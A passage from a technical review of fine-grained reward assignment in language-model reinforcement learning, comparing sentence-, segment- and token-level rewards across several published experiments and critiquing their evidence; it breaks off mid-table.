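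Their second experiment comes much closer. GPT-2 large wrote continuations of up to 48 tokens for prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and Google's Perspective tool scored the toxicity. One policy received one minus the toxicity of the full text, while the other received the drop in toxicity after each sentence. These drops add up to a constant minus the final toxicity, so the second reward redistributes the first, with the same scorer and objective in both runs.

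| Policy | Toxicity (worst of four samples) | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The figures are averages over three runs. Toxicity also fell much faster per training step with sentence rewards, although each text then needed several calls to the scorer.

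Wu and colleagues tuned each policy separately, so the two differed in more than reward placement. They used a KL coefficient of 0.1 for the sentence-level policy and 0.3 for the one with a single late reward, and found that a higher coefficient generally gives more fluent but more toxic text. The weaker penalty may therefore explain part of the drop in toxicity, but not why the text was also more fluent. They also used $\lambda=0.95$ for sentence rewards and 0.99 for the single late reward. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that reward placement alone can speed up learning, at least for short texts and a small model.

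A similar test in translation gave less clear results. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used a model that marks translation errors and grades their severity. They compared rewarding each token by the severity of any error there with giving the whole translation a single reward, averaged over the same error spans. From English to French, token rewards scored 87.17 on the automatic quality measure COMET22, against 86.08 for the single reward.

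That gain depended on the values assigned to each error severity. Ramos and colleagues gave correct tokens 8 points and minor, major and critical errors 4, 2 and 1. With the standard values of 0, −1, −5 and −25, training with token rewards scored 85.97, slightly below training with the single reward.

Human ratings were mixed. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations. One gave the token-level system 66.9 and a sentence-level system 66.8, and the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. In a second evaluation, with a stronger model and longer texts, the token-level system led by 2.3 points out of 100. Ramos and colleagues also report steadier training with the token-level system, citing its smoother reward curves, but they note that the two reward scales are not directly comparable.

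### The cost and reliability of span labels

Marking errors costs about as much as comparing answers. Wu and colleagues paid workers $1.65 per question for either task, and each took about six minutes, although workers compared four answers and marked errors in only one. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured the extra time more directly. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted what they liked and disliked and gave reasons. Both tasks require careful reading, which presumably takes most of the time.

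Reliability is a bigger problem than cost. Annotators in that study showed moderate agreement on which answer was better but negligible agreement on exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, so two people could mark different spans and both be right. A reward model trained on such labels would still learn that many faulty passages are fine.

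The labels can be useful without being used as rewards. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the disliked spans one at a time, then trained a model on each pair of successive versions. In human comparisons, this model reached an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary preferences. But training on these nearly identical pairs sometimes broke down completely with direct preference optimisation, a common method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model, and the successful runs used a different loss.

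Language models can mark spans far more cheaply than people can. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) put the cost of annotating 1,000 texts generated from data tables at about $500 for crowdworkers and $3.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. They checked samples by hand and judged about half of the models' annotations correct, compared with 45% of the crowdworkers'. Models do worse than people where the human annotators are more consistent. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), error spans from different rounds of human annotation had an overlap of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from four language models had an overlap of only 0.30 or 0.31 with the human annotations. With labels this noisy, rewards for whole sentences are safer than rewards for exact spans.

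### Aspect rewards only for good answers

Adding rewards from the start of training lets a policy trade overall quality for an easier aspect. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALaRM*, add aspect rewards only once an answer is good enough overall. With $h$ as the overall score, $\tau$ as a threshold and $a_j$ as the aspect reward for unit $j$, the total reward is

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}h & \text{if } h<\tau,\\[2pt] h+\sum_j\sigma(a_j) & \text{if } h\ge\tau,\end{cases}$$

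leaving out a constant weight on $h$. They reused the questions, starting policy and aspect reward models of Wu and colleagues, and took the overall score from UltraRM, an existing reward model with 13 billion parameters. About 30% of the starting policy's sampled answers passed the threshold.

The reasoning is that the overall score is reliable enough to train the policy to give decent answers, but too noisy to train it to give the best ones. Below the threshold, the policy cannot increase its reward by being accurate but unhelpful.

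The sigmoid function $\sigma$ makes every aspect reward positive, so that an answer above the threshold always earns more than one below it. But it also changes the factual reward for a correct sentence from +0.5 to 0.62, and for a false one from −0.5 to 0.38. Above the threshold, adding a false sentence therefore earns more than adding nothing, unless it lowers the overall score. Answers still did not grow out of control. They averaged 98 tokens, about the same as with a plain weighted sum and ten more than with the overall score alone.

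To choose which aspect to use, Lai and colleagues scored pairs of answers and kept factual accuracy, the aspect that disagreed least often with the overall score. This avoids conflicts between rewards, but an aspect that nearly always agrees with the overall score adds little information. In their own test of the alternatives, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, relevance had a slightly higher average win rate than factual accuracy (55.4% against 54.7%).

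With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the threshold method won 59.1% of decided comparisons against the overall score alone over three seeds, with a spread of 1.9 points. It won 54.0% against the weighted sum, with a spread of 5.9 points, and 49.2% against the factual reward alone. In Spanish-English translation, with a grammar reward, it won 51.0% against the overall score and 52.0% against the weighted sum. Combining rewards thus helped in question answering, but the evidence that the threshold improves on simple addition is weak. Lai and colleagues say the method stabilises the direction of training, but they report no measure of stability during training.

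### Giving each reward to its own tokens

When an algorithm turns several rewards into advantages, different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *GDPO* with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO on the summed rewards gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the second response passes both tests.

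GDPO instead normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. In a mathematics run, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. GDPO still gives every token in a response the same advantage.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MRTPO, which keeps GDPO's advantage for each reward and changes only how it is spread over the tokens. The rewards come from programs that check a response against some information, such as a required format or a reference answer. After the policy has written a response, MRTPO runs the response through the policy twice more, once with the information for all the checks in the prompt and once with the information for one check left out. A token counts as relevant to the omitted check if the policy's prediction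 at its position differs between the two runs.

Let $q_{k,t}\in[0,1]$ be the size of this change for reward $k$ at token $t$, measured as the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities, and let $\bar q_k$ be its average over the response. The advantage at token $t$, before rescaling across the batch, is

$$A_t=\sum_k w_{k,t}A_k,\qquad w_{k,t}=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}.$$

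Here $\beta$ is the share of each advantage that depends on relevance, and Zhai and colleagues set it to 0.5. The weights for each reward average 1, so the whole response gets the same credit as under GDPO.

Suppose a database query is in the right format but selects the wrong column, so it gets an advantage of +1 for format and −1 for correctness. Under GDPO, these cancel at every token, and the policy learns nothing from the response. Under MRTPO, a formatting tag might have weights of 2 for format and 0.5 for correctness, for a total advantage of +1.5. The wrong column might have weights of 0.5 and 3, for a total of −2.5. Weighting the two advantages separately can reverse the sign at individual tokens, which reweighting a single advantage cannot do.

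The weights depend on the finished response through the average $\bar q_k$ and sometimes through an error message that the full query triggers. The update can therefore be biased, as with other weights computed after the response is complete. Zhai and colleagues limit the possible effect of this bias by phasing in the weights over ten steps and capping how much credit they can shift.

They compared the two methods on writing database queries (SQL), following instructions with 5 to 13 constraints, and calling software tools. The table gives average accuracy in percent with the standard deviation over three to five seeds. The tool-calling results are for the "live" part of the benchmark.

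| Task | Model | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 67.32 ± 1.66 | 68.60 ± 0.15 |
| SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 71.55 ± 0.27 | 73.15 ± 0.19 |
| Instructions | Qwen3 4B | 61.37 ± 0.77 | 62.54 ± 0.32 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.67 ± 0.77 | 57.36 ± 0.63 |
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.05 ± 2.40 | 68.66 ± 0.92 |
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5 3B | 68.86 ± 0.41 | 69.58 ± 0.66 |

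MRTPO is ahead with all six models, though several of the gaps are no larger than the spread between seeds. That spread is smaller under MRTPO for five of the six models, a possible sign of steadier training, but three to five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

The training curves show a larger effect. In tool calling with the smallest model, the median run needed 13 steps to reach a format reward of 0.8, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. On SQL, the 7B model passed GDPO's final accuracy at step 60 of 100. Each step takes 10% to 20% longer because of the extra passes through the policy, but most of the speed advantage remains at matched compute. The 60 steps on SQL, for example, take as long as 66 to 72 steps of GDPO.

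Zhai and colleagues did two further runs with the 7B model on SQL to test whether the gain came from where the weights were placed. When they shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, accuracy fell to 71.03%, slightly below GDPO. When they used one set of weights for all rewards, it was 72.56%. So about 1.0 of the 1.6 points gained came from finding the important tokens, and the other 0.6 from giving each reward its own weights.

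This comparison isolates the effect of credit placement far better than the question-answering experiment of Wu and colleagues. However, MRTPO uses the reference answer to place the credit, while GDPO uses it only to decide whether a response passes, so some of the gain may come from that extra information. MRTPO also cannot work for a reward that isn't based on a reference answer, such as a limit on length.

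These experiments also do not test human preference. The closest measure is a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against criteria written by people. The share of responses that met every criterion rose from 38.9% to 39.4% with the 4B model and from 26.1% to 26.2% with the 7B model. Both increases are within the variation between random seeds.

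## Segment rewards learned from comparisons of whole responses

Most preference data compare whole responses and don't mark individual errors. A reward model can still learn to score segments from such data if it combines its segment scores into one score per response for the Bradley-Terry loss. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a model for segments of a few words. They compared it with versions that score tokens, sentences or whole responses, and trained a policy on each with PPO.

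### Cutting text where the next token is hard to predict

A token is often only part of a word, which makes it hard to judge alone. Yin and colleagues therefore look for short stretches of text with a complete meaning, and they use the language model's own uncertainty to find them. At each position $i$ they take the model from before reinforcement learning, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, and compute the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

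$$H_i=-\sum_v \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(v\mid x,y_{<i})\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(v\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

A new segment starts at token $i$ if $H_i$ is above a cutoff. Entropy is low in the middle of a name or a set phrase, where the text so far nearly determines the next token, and higher where a new phrase begins. The main experiments use a cutoff of 1.75, or 2.0 for the largest model. With natural logarithms, 1.75 is the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely tokens.

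Yin and colleagues used the same code for their segment-level, token-level and sequence-level reward models. A cutoff of 0 makes every token a segment, and a cutoff of 1,000 leaves the response in one piece. For the sentence-level model, they split the text at line breaks and punctuation, including commas and colons, so many of the "sentences" were really clauses.

Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25, which give segments of about three to seven words on average, led to much better policies than a cutoff of 1.5, which gives shorter segments.

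### From segment scores to a comparison

The reward model reads a response from left to right and gives each segment $a_k$ a score $r_\phi(s_k,a_k)$, where $s_k$ is the prompt and all earlier segments. The score of a response with $K$ segments is the average,

$$e_\phi(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_\phi(s_k,a_k),$$

and this average takes the place of the single score in the Bradley-Terry loss.

Segment scores of 2 and 0 give the same loss as scores of 0 and 2, so a single comparison can't show which segment was better. Only patterns across many comparisons can show that, and Yin and colleagues used about 700,000 comparisons.

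Adding a constant $c$ to every segment's score leaves the loss unchanged, as it does when each response has a single score. With a single score, the constant is also harmless in reinforcement learning. But PPO adds up the segment rewards, so a response with $K$ segments gains $cK$. This rewards the policy for writing more segments if $c$ is positive and for stopping early if $c$ is negative.

### Normalising by position

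PPO implementations usually normalise each new score by subtracting the mean of the reward model's scores and dividing by their standard deviation. Using the same mean and standard deviation for all segments would settle the constant, but it would give strongly negative rewards to the greetings and stock phrases that often open responses, because the reward model scores these low. The policy then learns to leave them out even where they belong, producing what Yin and colleagues call an "impolite LM".

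They instead let the mean and the standard deviation depend on where a segment falls in the response. They scored 60,000 examples sampled from the preference data, recorded the position $p=k/K$ of each segment, and fitted

$$\mathrm{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu,\qquad \mathrm{Std}(p)=w_\sigma\log p+b_\sigma.$$

The normalised reward is $\hat r_k=(r_k-\mathrm{Mean}(p))/\mathrm{Std}(p)$.

Suppose segments a tenth of the way through a response score 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and final segments score 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An early segment that scores 0.2 is above average for its position, so its normalised reward is +1. A final segment that scores 0.8 is below average for its position, so its normalised reward is −0.5. If both were normalised with a single mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, they would get −0.75 and +0.75, with the wrong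 sign in both cases.

The position $p$ depends on the number of segments in the finished response, so this reward depends on later text. With the example's fitted curves, a raw score of 0.2 for the second segment gives a reward of +1 if the response has 20 segments, but about −2.7 if it has four. A later token that ends the response early changes this reward, but that token's return-to-go does not include it. The update can therefore be biased, as with other credit computed from the finished response.

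### Spreading a segment's reward over its tokens

Yin and colleagues then divide each segment's normalised reward evenly among its tokens. Each token of $a_k$ gets

$$\tilde r=\frac{\hat r_k}{|a_k|},$$

where $|a_k|$ is the number of tokens in the segment. They call this interpolation. PPO still updates the policy token by token, unlike methods that treat several tokens as one action in the update itself.

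The even split leaves a response's total reward unchanged but changes the credit within each segment. Suppose the last token of a ten-token segment makes a statement false. The split puts nine tenths of the resulting penalty on the earlier tokens, so the last token's return-to-go includes only one tenth of it. Putting the whole reward on the segment's last token would avoid this. Any justification for splitting has to be practical, for instance that PPO's critic might learn a denser signal more easily.

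### Results with four sizes of unit

The policies started from three models. Phi3-mini Instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters, had already been through preference training. A Phi3.1-mini of the same size and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had been fine-tuned only on example answers. Yin and colleagues kept the KL coefficient and the learning rates the same for every unit. They initialised the critic from the same model as the policy, so the single-reward baseline had a full-sized critic, unlike the baseline in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

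The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures in the table are win rates over 805 prompts, adjusted with the benchmark's correction for length. The Arena-Hard figures cover 500 prompts and are not corrected for length. The character and token columns give the average answer length on each benchmark.

| Starting model | Unit of reward | AlpacaEval (%) | Characters | Arena-Hard (%) | Tokens | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
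| Phi3-mini Instruct | Before PPO | 18.89 | 1,473 | 25.1 | 490 | 7.33 |
| | Whole response | 27.05 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 623 | 7.46 |
| | Sentence | 25.56 | 2,626 | 32.8 | 671 | 7.51 |
| | Segment | 31.05 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 593 | 7.65 |
| | Token | 27.82 | 1,940 | 27.2 | 533 | 7.58 |
| Phi3.1-mini | Before PPO | 14.93 | 1,271 | 14.5 | 476 | 7.00 |
| | Whole response | 19.39 | 1,542 | 19.5 | 524 | 7.26 |
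| | Segment | 26.19 | 1,795 | 28.5 | 585 | 7.49 |
| | Token | 22.48 | 1,687 | 23.2 | 525 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | Before PPO | 16.31 | 1,221 | 10.4 | 469 | 6.82 |
| | Whole response | 21.20 | 2,218 | 18.7 | 513 | 7.11 |
| | Segment | 25.11 | 2,264 | 30.4 | 616 | 7.15 |
| | Token | 23.84 | 1,744 | 26.0 | 622 | 7.13 |

Segment rewards beat a single reward on every benchmark with every model. The lead on AlpacaEval is about 4 to 7 points, clearly more than the roughly one-point spread that Lambert gives for repeated runs on a newer version of the test. The largest lead is 11.7 points, on Arena-Hard with Llama 3. Length may explain part of it, because the segment policy wrote 20% more tokens there. But length cannot explain the lead on Arena-Hard with Phi3-mini Instruct, where the segment policy wrote shorter answers than the single-reward policy.

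Sentence rewards encouraged longer answers. The policy trained with them wrote answers about a fifth longer than the policy trained with a single reward. Its AlpacaEval win rate was higher before the correction for length (32.92% against 29.07%) but lower after it.

With two of the three models Yin and colleagues tested, the token policy beat the single-reward policy on all three benchmarks. With one of those two, Llama 3, it also came within 1.3 points of the segment policy on AlpacaEval while giving much shorter answers. These results count against their conclusion, drawn from the third model, Phi3-mini Instruct, that token rewards do not generally improve on a single reward.

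Two further runs with Phi3-mini Instruct mixed the reward models. In one, the segment reward model supplied only its average score, as a single reward for the whole response. The policy scored 27.15% on AlpacaEval and 30.9% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as with the ordinary reward model. So the segment model was no more useful than the ordinary one for scoring whole responses, and the improvement came from using its scores segment by segment. This is stronger evidence for finer rewards than the main comparison, although the objectives differed slightly. This run maximised an average of segment scores, whereas the segment-by-segment run maximised a sum of normalised scores.

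In the other run, the ordinary reward model, trained only on whole responses, scored the segments. AlpacaEval fell to 14.39%, below the score before any reinforcement learning, and the answers shrank to 691 characters. Segment rewards can therefore lower performance when the reward model has never learned to score unfinished text.

The single-reward policies also got worse at school mathematics. Phi3-mini Instruct scored 81.6% on the GSM8K test before PPO. Its score fell to 77.8% with the ordinary single reward and 78.6% with the averaged segment score, but rose to between 84.1% and 87.3% with sentence, segment or token rewards. The PPO prompts came from a general instruction dataset, so this gain was a side effect.

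All of these are final scores. Yin and colleagues do not report the spread between seeds or any measure of stability during training, so their results are evidence only about the quality of the final model.

### When the details outweigh the unit

Further runs with Phi3-mini Instruct used the same segments and reward model but changed the normalisation or the interpolation. The last row repeats the result for a single reward.

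| Version | AlpacaEval (%) | Characters | Arena-Hard (%) | Tokens | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full segment method | 31.05 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 593 | 7.65 |
| No normalisation | 19.64 | 2,446 | 29.9 | 625 | 7.25 |
| One mean and spread for all segments | 17.34 | 2,420 | 31.3 | 639 | 7.14 |
| Mean and spread of final segments | 20.30 | 2,551 | 29.2 | 641 | 7.10 |
| Reward not spread over tokens | 25.98 | 2,666 | 39.1 | 675 | 7.45 |
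| Full reward repeated on each token | 26.34 | 1,795 | 23.0 | 512 | 7.42 |
| Single reward for the response | 27.05 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 623 | 7.46 |

Without position-aware normalisation, the segment method scores 7 to 10 points lower on AlpacaEval than a single reward for the whole response. The choice of normaliser therefore has about three times as much effect as the change from whole responses to segments. An experimenter who normalised in the usual way would have concluded that segment rewards do harm. Likewise, the weaker results for sentences and tokens are evidence against those units only if their rewards were normalised as carefully.

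Interpolation mainly affects response length. Putting a segment's whole reward on one token, with zeros elsewhere, made answers 18% longer than splitting it evenly, although both methods give any response the same total reward. Repeating the full reward on every token made answers much shorter. It also changes the total, because a 20-token segment then counts ten times as much as a two-token one. Yin and colleagues found that long responses usually contain a few segments with very negative rewards. In their explanation, the zeros dilute this penalty and the repetition exaggerates it.

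They chose the even split, but the table doesn't clearly support that choice. Leaving the reward on one token gave the best Arena-Hard score, 39.1%, but a lower AlpacaEval score than the single reward. Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length and this version wrote the longest answers, so length probably accounts for some of the difference.

### Sentence scores with learned weights

Averaging gives a greeting the same weight as the key sentence of an answer. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) let the reward model learn how much weight to give each sentence. They split responses with SaT, a small neural network trained to find sentence boundaries, because full stops also occur in decimals and code.

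The reward for sentence $c_i$ is the change in the score when the sentence is added,

$$\hat r_i=r_\phi(x,c_1,\dots,c_i)-r_\phi(x,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}),$$

and the score of a response with $n$ sentences is a weighted sum:

$$R_\phi(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\hat r_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\big(q_n^{\top}k_i\big).$$

The vector $k_i$ represents the text up to the end of sentence $i$, and $q_n$ represents the whole response. The reward model computes both, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains them along with the scores. Sentence $i$ gets a high weight if $k_i$ closely matches $q_n$. A constant added to all the scores cancels in the differences, so it does not reward extra sentences, although it can when the scores are averaged.

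The method needs unequal weights, because with equal weights the intermediate scores cancel and leave an ordinary whole-response reward. In the earlier three-sentence example, the differences are +2, −1.5 and +0.5. Equal weights of one third give 0.33, while weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.4 − 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.2. When later sentences have larger weights, a response that peaks early and then declines scores lower than one that improves steadily to the same final score.

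Qiu and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on 64,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. Averaged across categories, the sentence model picked the better response 80.7% of the time, the whole-response model 78.0% and the token-level model 76.4%. Most of the gain over the whole-response model came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.9%. On safety the two models were almost equal, at 77.2% and 77.0%.

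In best-of-$n$ selection with 32 candidate answers per prompt, the sentence model's choices also had a win rate more than five percentage points higher than the other reward models' choices. Best-of-$n$ uses only the total score, so this advantage comes from a better reward model rather than from credit assignment.

### The same total with and without sentence rewards

Qiu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with the reinforcement-learning algorithm Reinforce++, which limits updates as PPO does but has no critic. They put each weighted reward $w_i\hat r_i$ on the last token of its sentence, and each token's advantage is its return-to-go minus the KL penalty from that token onwards. The weights depend on the whole response, so this way of assigning credit does not meet the condition for an unbiased update.

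The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3, as judge, preferred the sentence-level policy to each alternative on the AlpacaEval prompts.

| Opponent | Wins for the sentence-level policy (%) | After length correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| Whole-response model, single reward | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Token-level model, token rewards | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Whole-response model, sentence rewards | 76.5 | 59.5 |
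| Sentence-level model, single reward | 55.8 | 53.4 |

Most of the advantage over the usual single reward disappears after accounting for length. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points, so 51.4% is indistinguishable from a draw.

The bottom row gives the comparison missing from Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment. Both policies were trained with the same reward model, algorithm and total reward for any given response, and only the placement of the reward differed. The sentence-level policy won 55.8% of the time, or 53.4% after the correction, which is just under two standard errors from a draw. The standard error covers only variation from the choice of prompts, not variation from retraining each policy with another seed, which could easily be as large.

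Sentence rewards taken from the whole-response model did badly. The sentence-level policy beat the policy trained on them 76.5% of the time, almost as often as it beat the policy without reinforcement learning. In theory, rewarding the differences between prefix scores only redistributes the usual reward and should do no harm. A likely explanation is that the whole-response model's scores for unfinished text are very noisy, and Reinforce++ has no critic to reduce the noise. This result and the collapse of answer length in the similar experiment by Yin and colleagues show that poor intermediate scores can harm training even when the rewards add up to the same total.

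Further runs changed how sentence scores are computed and combined. The win rates below are for each variant against the full method, so 50% means equal quality.

| Sentence reward | Combination | RewardBench accuracy (%) | Win rate against the full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in scores | Average | 78.00 | 24.8 |
| Raw score | Average | 78.09 | 40.1 |
| Raw score | Learned weights | 79.80 | 47.1 |
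| Difference in scores | Learned weights | 80.72 | 50.0 |

Taking differences helped only when combined with learned weights. When the differences are averaged instead, the reward model is in effect an ordinary whole-response model, and its 24.8% is close to the 23.5% implied by the earlier result for sentence rewards from such a model. Yin and colleagues combine segments by averaging their raw scores, and here too that method performed poorly with sentences.

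The quality of the sentence splitter also mattered. Replacing the three-layer version of SaT with a one-layer version gave a win rate of 39.0% against the full method. A nine-layer version gave 50.1%, but training the policy took 20% longer.

Qiu and colleagues also plotted the reward during one pass through the training prompts. It rose faster with sentence rewards than with a single reward from the same model, and they present this as evidence of efficiency. The plot shows progress on the training reward, but they report no measure of stability, such as KL drift or the spread between seeds.

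### Masking segments that disagree with the whole response

Segment scores can also decide which parts of a response to train on. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, begin with a reward for each token and cut the text at "pivot tokens", where the reward changes sharply from one token to the next. They then compare each segment with the verdict on the whole response and drop the segments that disagree:

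$$M=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the response is good and } R>b,\\ 1 & \text{if the response is bad and } R\le b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R$ is the reward of the segment and $b$ is a threshold. Training skips every token whose mask $M$ is 0. Li and colleagues add a neutral zone of width $\delta$ on each side of the threshold to keep small fluctuations from producing tiny segments. A token counts as good only above $b+\delta$ and as bad only below $b-\delta$. They borrowed the idea from the Schmitt trigger, an electronic switch that ignores small changes in voltage.

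The mask is a form of reweighting that avoids giving the largest penalty to the best sentence of a poor response. In the three-sentence example, with an advantage of 0.6 and a threshold of 0, the sentences get 0.6, 0 and 0.6, so the update no longer reinforces the bad one. If the response had an advantage of −0.3, they would get 0, −0.3 and 0. The mask still cannot make a bad sentence less likely when the response as a whole is good.

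Li and colleagues justify segments with a formula for the total error in the rewards. For $K$ segments $S_1,\dots,S_K$, it is

$$\mathrm{err}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_k+Kc^2,\qquad D_k=\sum_{t\in S_k}(r_t-r_k)^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward of token $t$, $r_k$ is the reward of its segment and $c^2$ is the variance of the noise. Longer segments increase the first term because they group unlike tokens together. More segments increase the second. The best choice is then a small number of segments whose tokens deserve similar rewards.

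The second term is correct if each segment's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards and the noise is independent across tokens, because averaging then cancels much of the noise. Li and colleagues also allow the last token's reward to be used as the reward for the whole segment. In that case no noise cancels, every token in the segment has the same error, and the total noise is $c^2$ times the number of tokens, regardless of segment length.

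Whether more segments help also depends on the kind of feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du and colleagues (2025) analysed a general problem in which an agent receives feedback on each of $m$ segments. With pass-or-fail feedback, the agent's regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) fell exponentially as $m$ increased. When the feedback was the sum of the rewards in each segment, increasing $m$ made no significant difference. Unlike a language model trained on comparisons of whole responses, the agent in this analysis receives genuine feedback on every segment.

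### The claim that token rewards are far noisier

Li and colleagues write that token-level rewards often have variances "1-2 orders of magnitude higher" than sequence-level signals, and that the resulting noise makes training unstable. Their evidence is a plot of token, step and sequence rewards for illustrative text. They do not give a table of variances, the number of responses or a procedure for putting the rewards on a common scale.

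The ratio of variances means little unless the rewards share a common scale. If a response's score is the sum of 100 independent token rewards with equal variance, each token reward's variance is two orders of magnitude lower than the score's. Rescaling the token rewards could reverse the result. The comparison is also ambiguous. A sequence-level reward has zero variance within a response, so the comparison must use its variance across responses, which is a different quantity from the variance of token rewards within a response.

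Rewards can also vary between tokens without being noisy. A false date and a correct name in the same sentence should have different rewards, and in the error formula, such differences are part of the true reward. To show that token rewards destabilise training, an experiment would need to measure the variance of the updates, or compare runs with different units over several seeds. Li and colleagues do neither. They compare training with and without the mask and track win rates during training, but they report no measure of stability.

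Masking did improve the final results, typically raising the win rate against the starting model by about 10 points, to as much as 86%. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B on 1,000 held-out prompts, with three human annotators and GPT-4 voting on each pair of answers.

They also averaged scores over 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code:

| Training method | Without the mask (%) | With the mask (%) |
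|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79.23 | 80.44 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 80.26 | 81.10 |
| Rejection sampling (training on the best samples) | 78.61 | 80.52 |

The starting model scored 79.45%, so PPO and rejection sampling without the mask slightly reduced its average. The gains from masking are uneven across tests. With PPO, more than 40% of the improvement comes from HumanEval, a coding test with only about 160 problems, where the score rose from 56.3% to 62.5%. The average gain over the other 11 tests is about 0.75 points.

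## Spreading one reward-model score over tokens

The segment methods above need a reward model trained to score parts of a response. Another approach avoids this training by using an ordinary reward model and estimating how much each token contributed to its score for the finished response. Researchers have based these estimates on the reward model's attention weights, its scores for incomplete text, and its gradients. A related method takes token rewards from a second language model trained on preference data.

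### Attention weights

A transformer computes its internal state at each token as a mixture of information from the text so far, and attention weights set the proportions. The reward model computes its score from the last token. In attention-based credit (ABC), Chan and colleagues therefore take the final layer's weights from that token to every token of the response. They average these over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescale them to add up to 1. A token with weight $\alpha_t$ gets the reward

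$$r_t=\alpha_t\,R(x,y).$$

In the three-sentence example, attention weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 would split the score of 1 into +0.3, +0.5 and +0.2. The second sentence makes the response worse, but it gets the most credit because it has the largest attention weight. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total score. That sign is partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how the reward model ranks responses. If all scores were 2 lower, the sentences would get −0.3, −0.5 and −0.2.

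The experiments date from early 2024, and the models are small by current standards. Chan and colleagues compared ABC with a single reward and with an equal split, which gives every token the same share of the score. They used PPO with the same settings for all three. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Policy | Single reward | Equal split | ABC |
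|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | GPT-J 6B | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

On film reviews, with ten runs per method, ABC reached the single-reward policy's best reward in fewer than half the steps. Its runs also varied less, and it earned more reward at almost every level of KL divergence. When Chan and colleagues forced the policy to write longer reviews, up to 160 tokens, single-reward runs often found a good policy and then diverged. Both ABC and the equal split remained stable, even though the equal split contains no information about which tokens mattered.

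Some of ABC's benefit may come simply from giving rewards earlier, because PPO discounts distant rewards. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the critic still predicts zero everywhere. In a 150-token response, the first token's advantage then includes only about 0.05% of a reward given at the end, but about 13% of one split equally over all tokens. Raising $\lambda$ might therefore have achieved much the same. Chan and colleagues say they did not search extensively for settings that would make the single reward more stable.

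In dialogue, an AlpacaEval judge preferred the ABC policy to the single-reward policy 69.3% of the time. Splitting the score equally over tokens produced almost as much training reward as ABC on this task, so early rewards may also explain much of that preference.

### Differences between prefix scores

RED, a method from Li and colleagues, sets each token's reward to the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. This adds almost no computation, because the reward model already computes an internal state at every token, and the layer that turns the last state into a score can also score the others.

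RED was tested with PPO on three models of seven or eight billion parameters. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the starting model's, minus the percentage in which it chose the starting model's.

| Task | Model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 lead, PPO | GPT-4 lead, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
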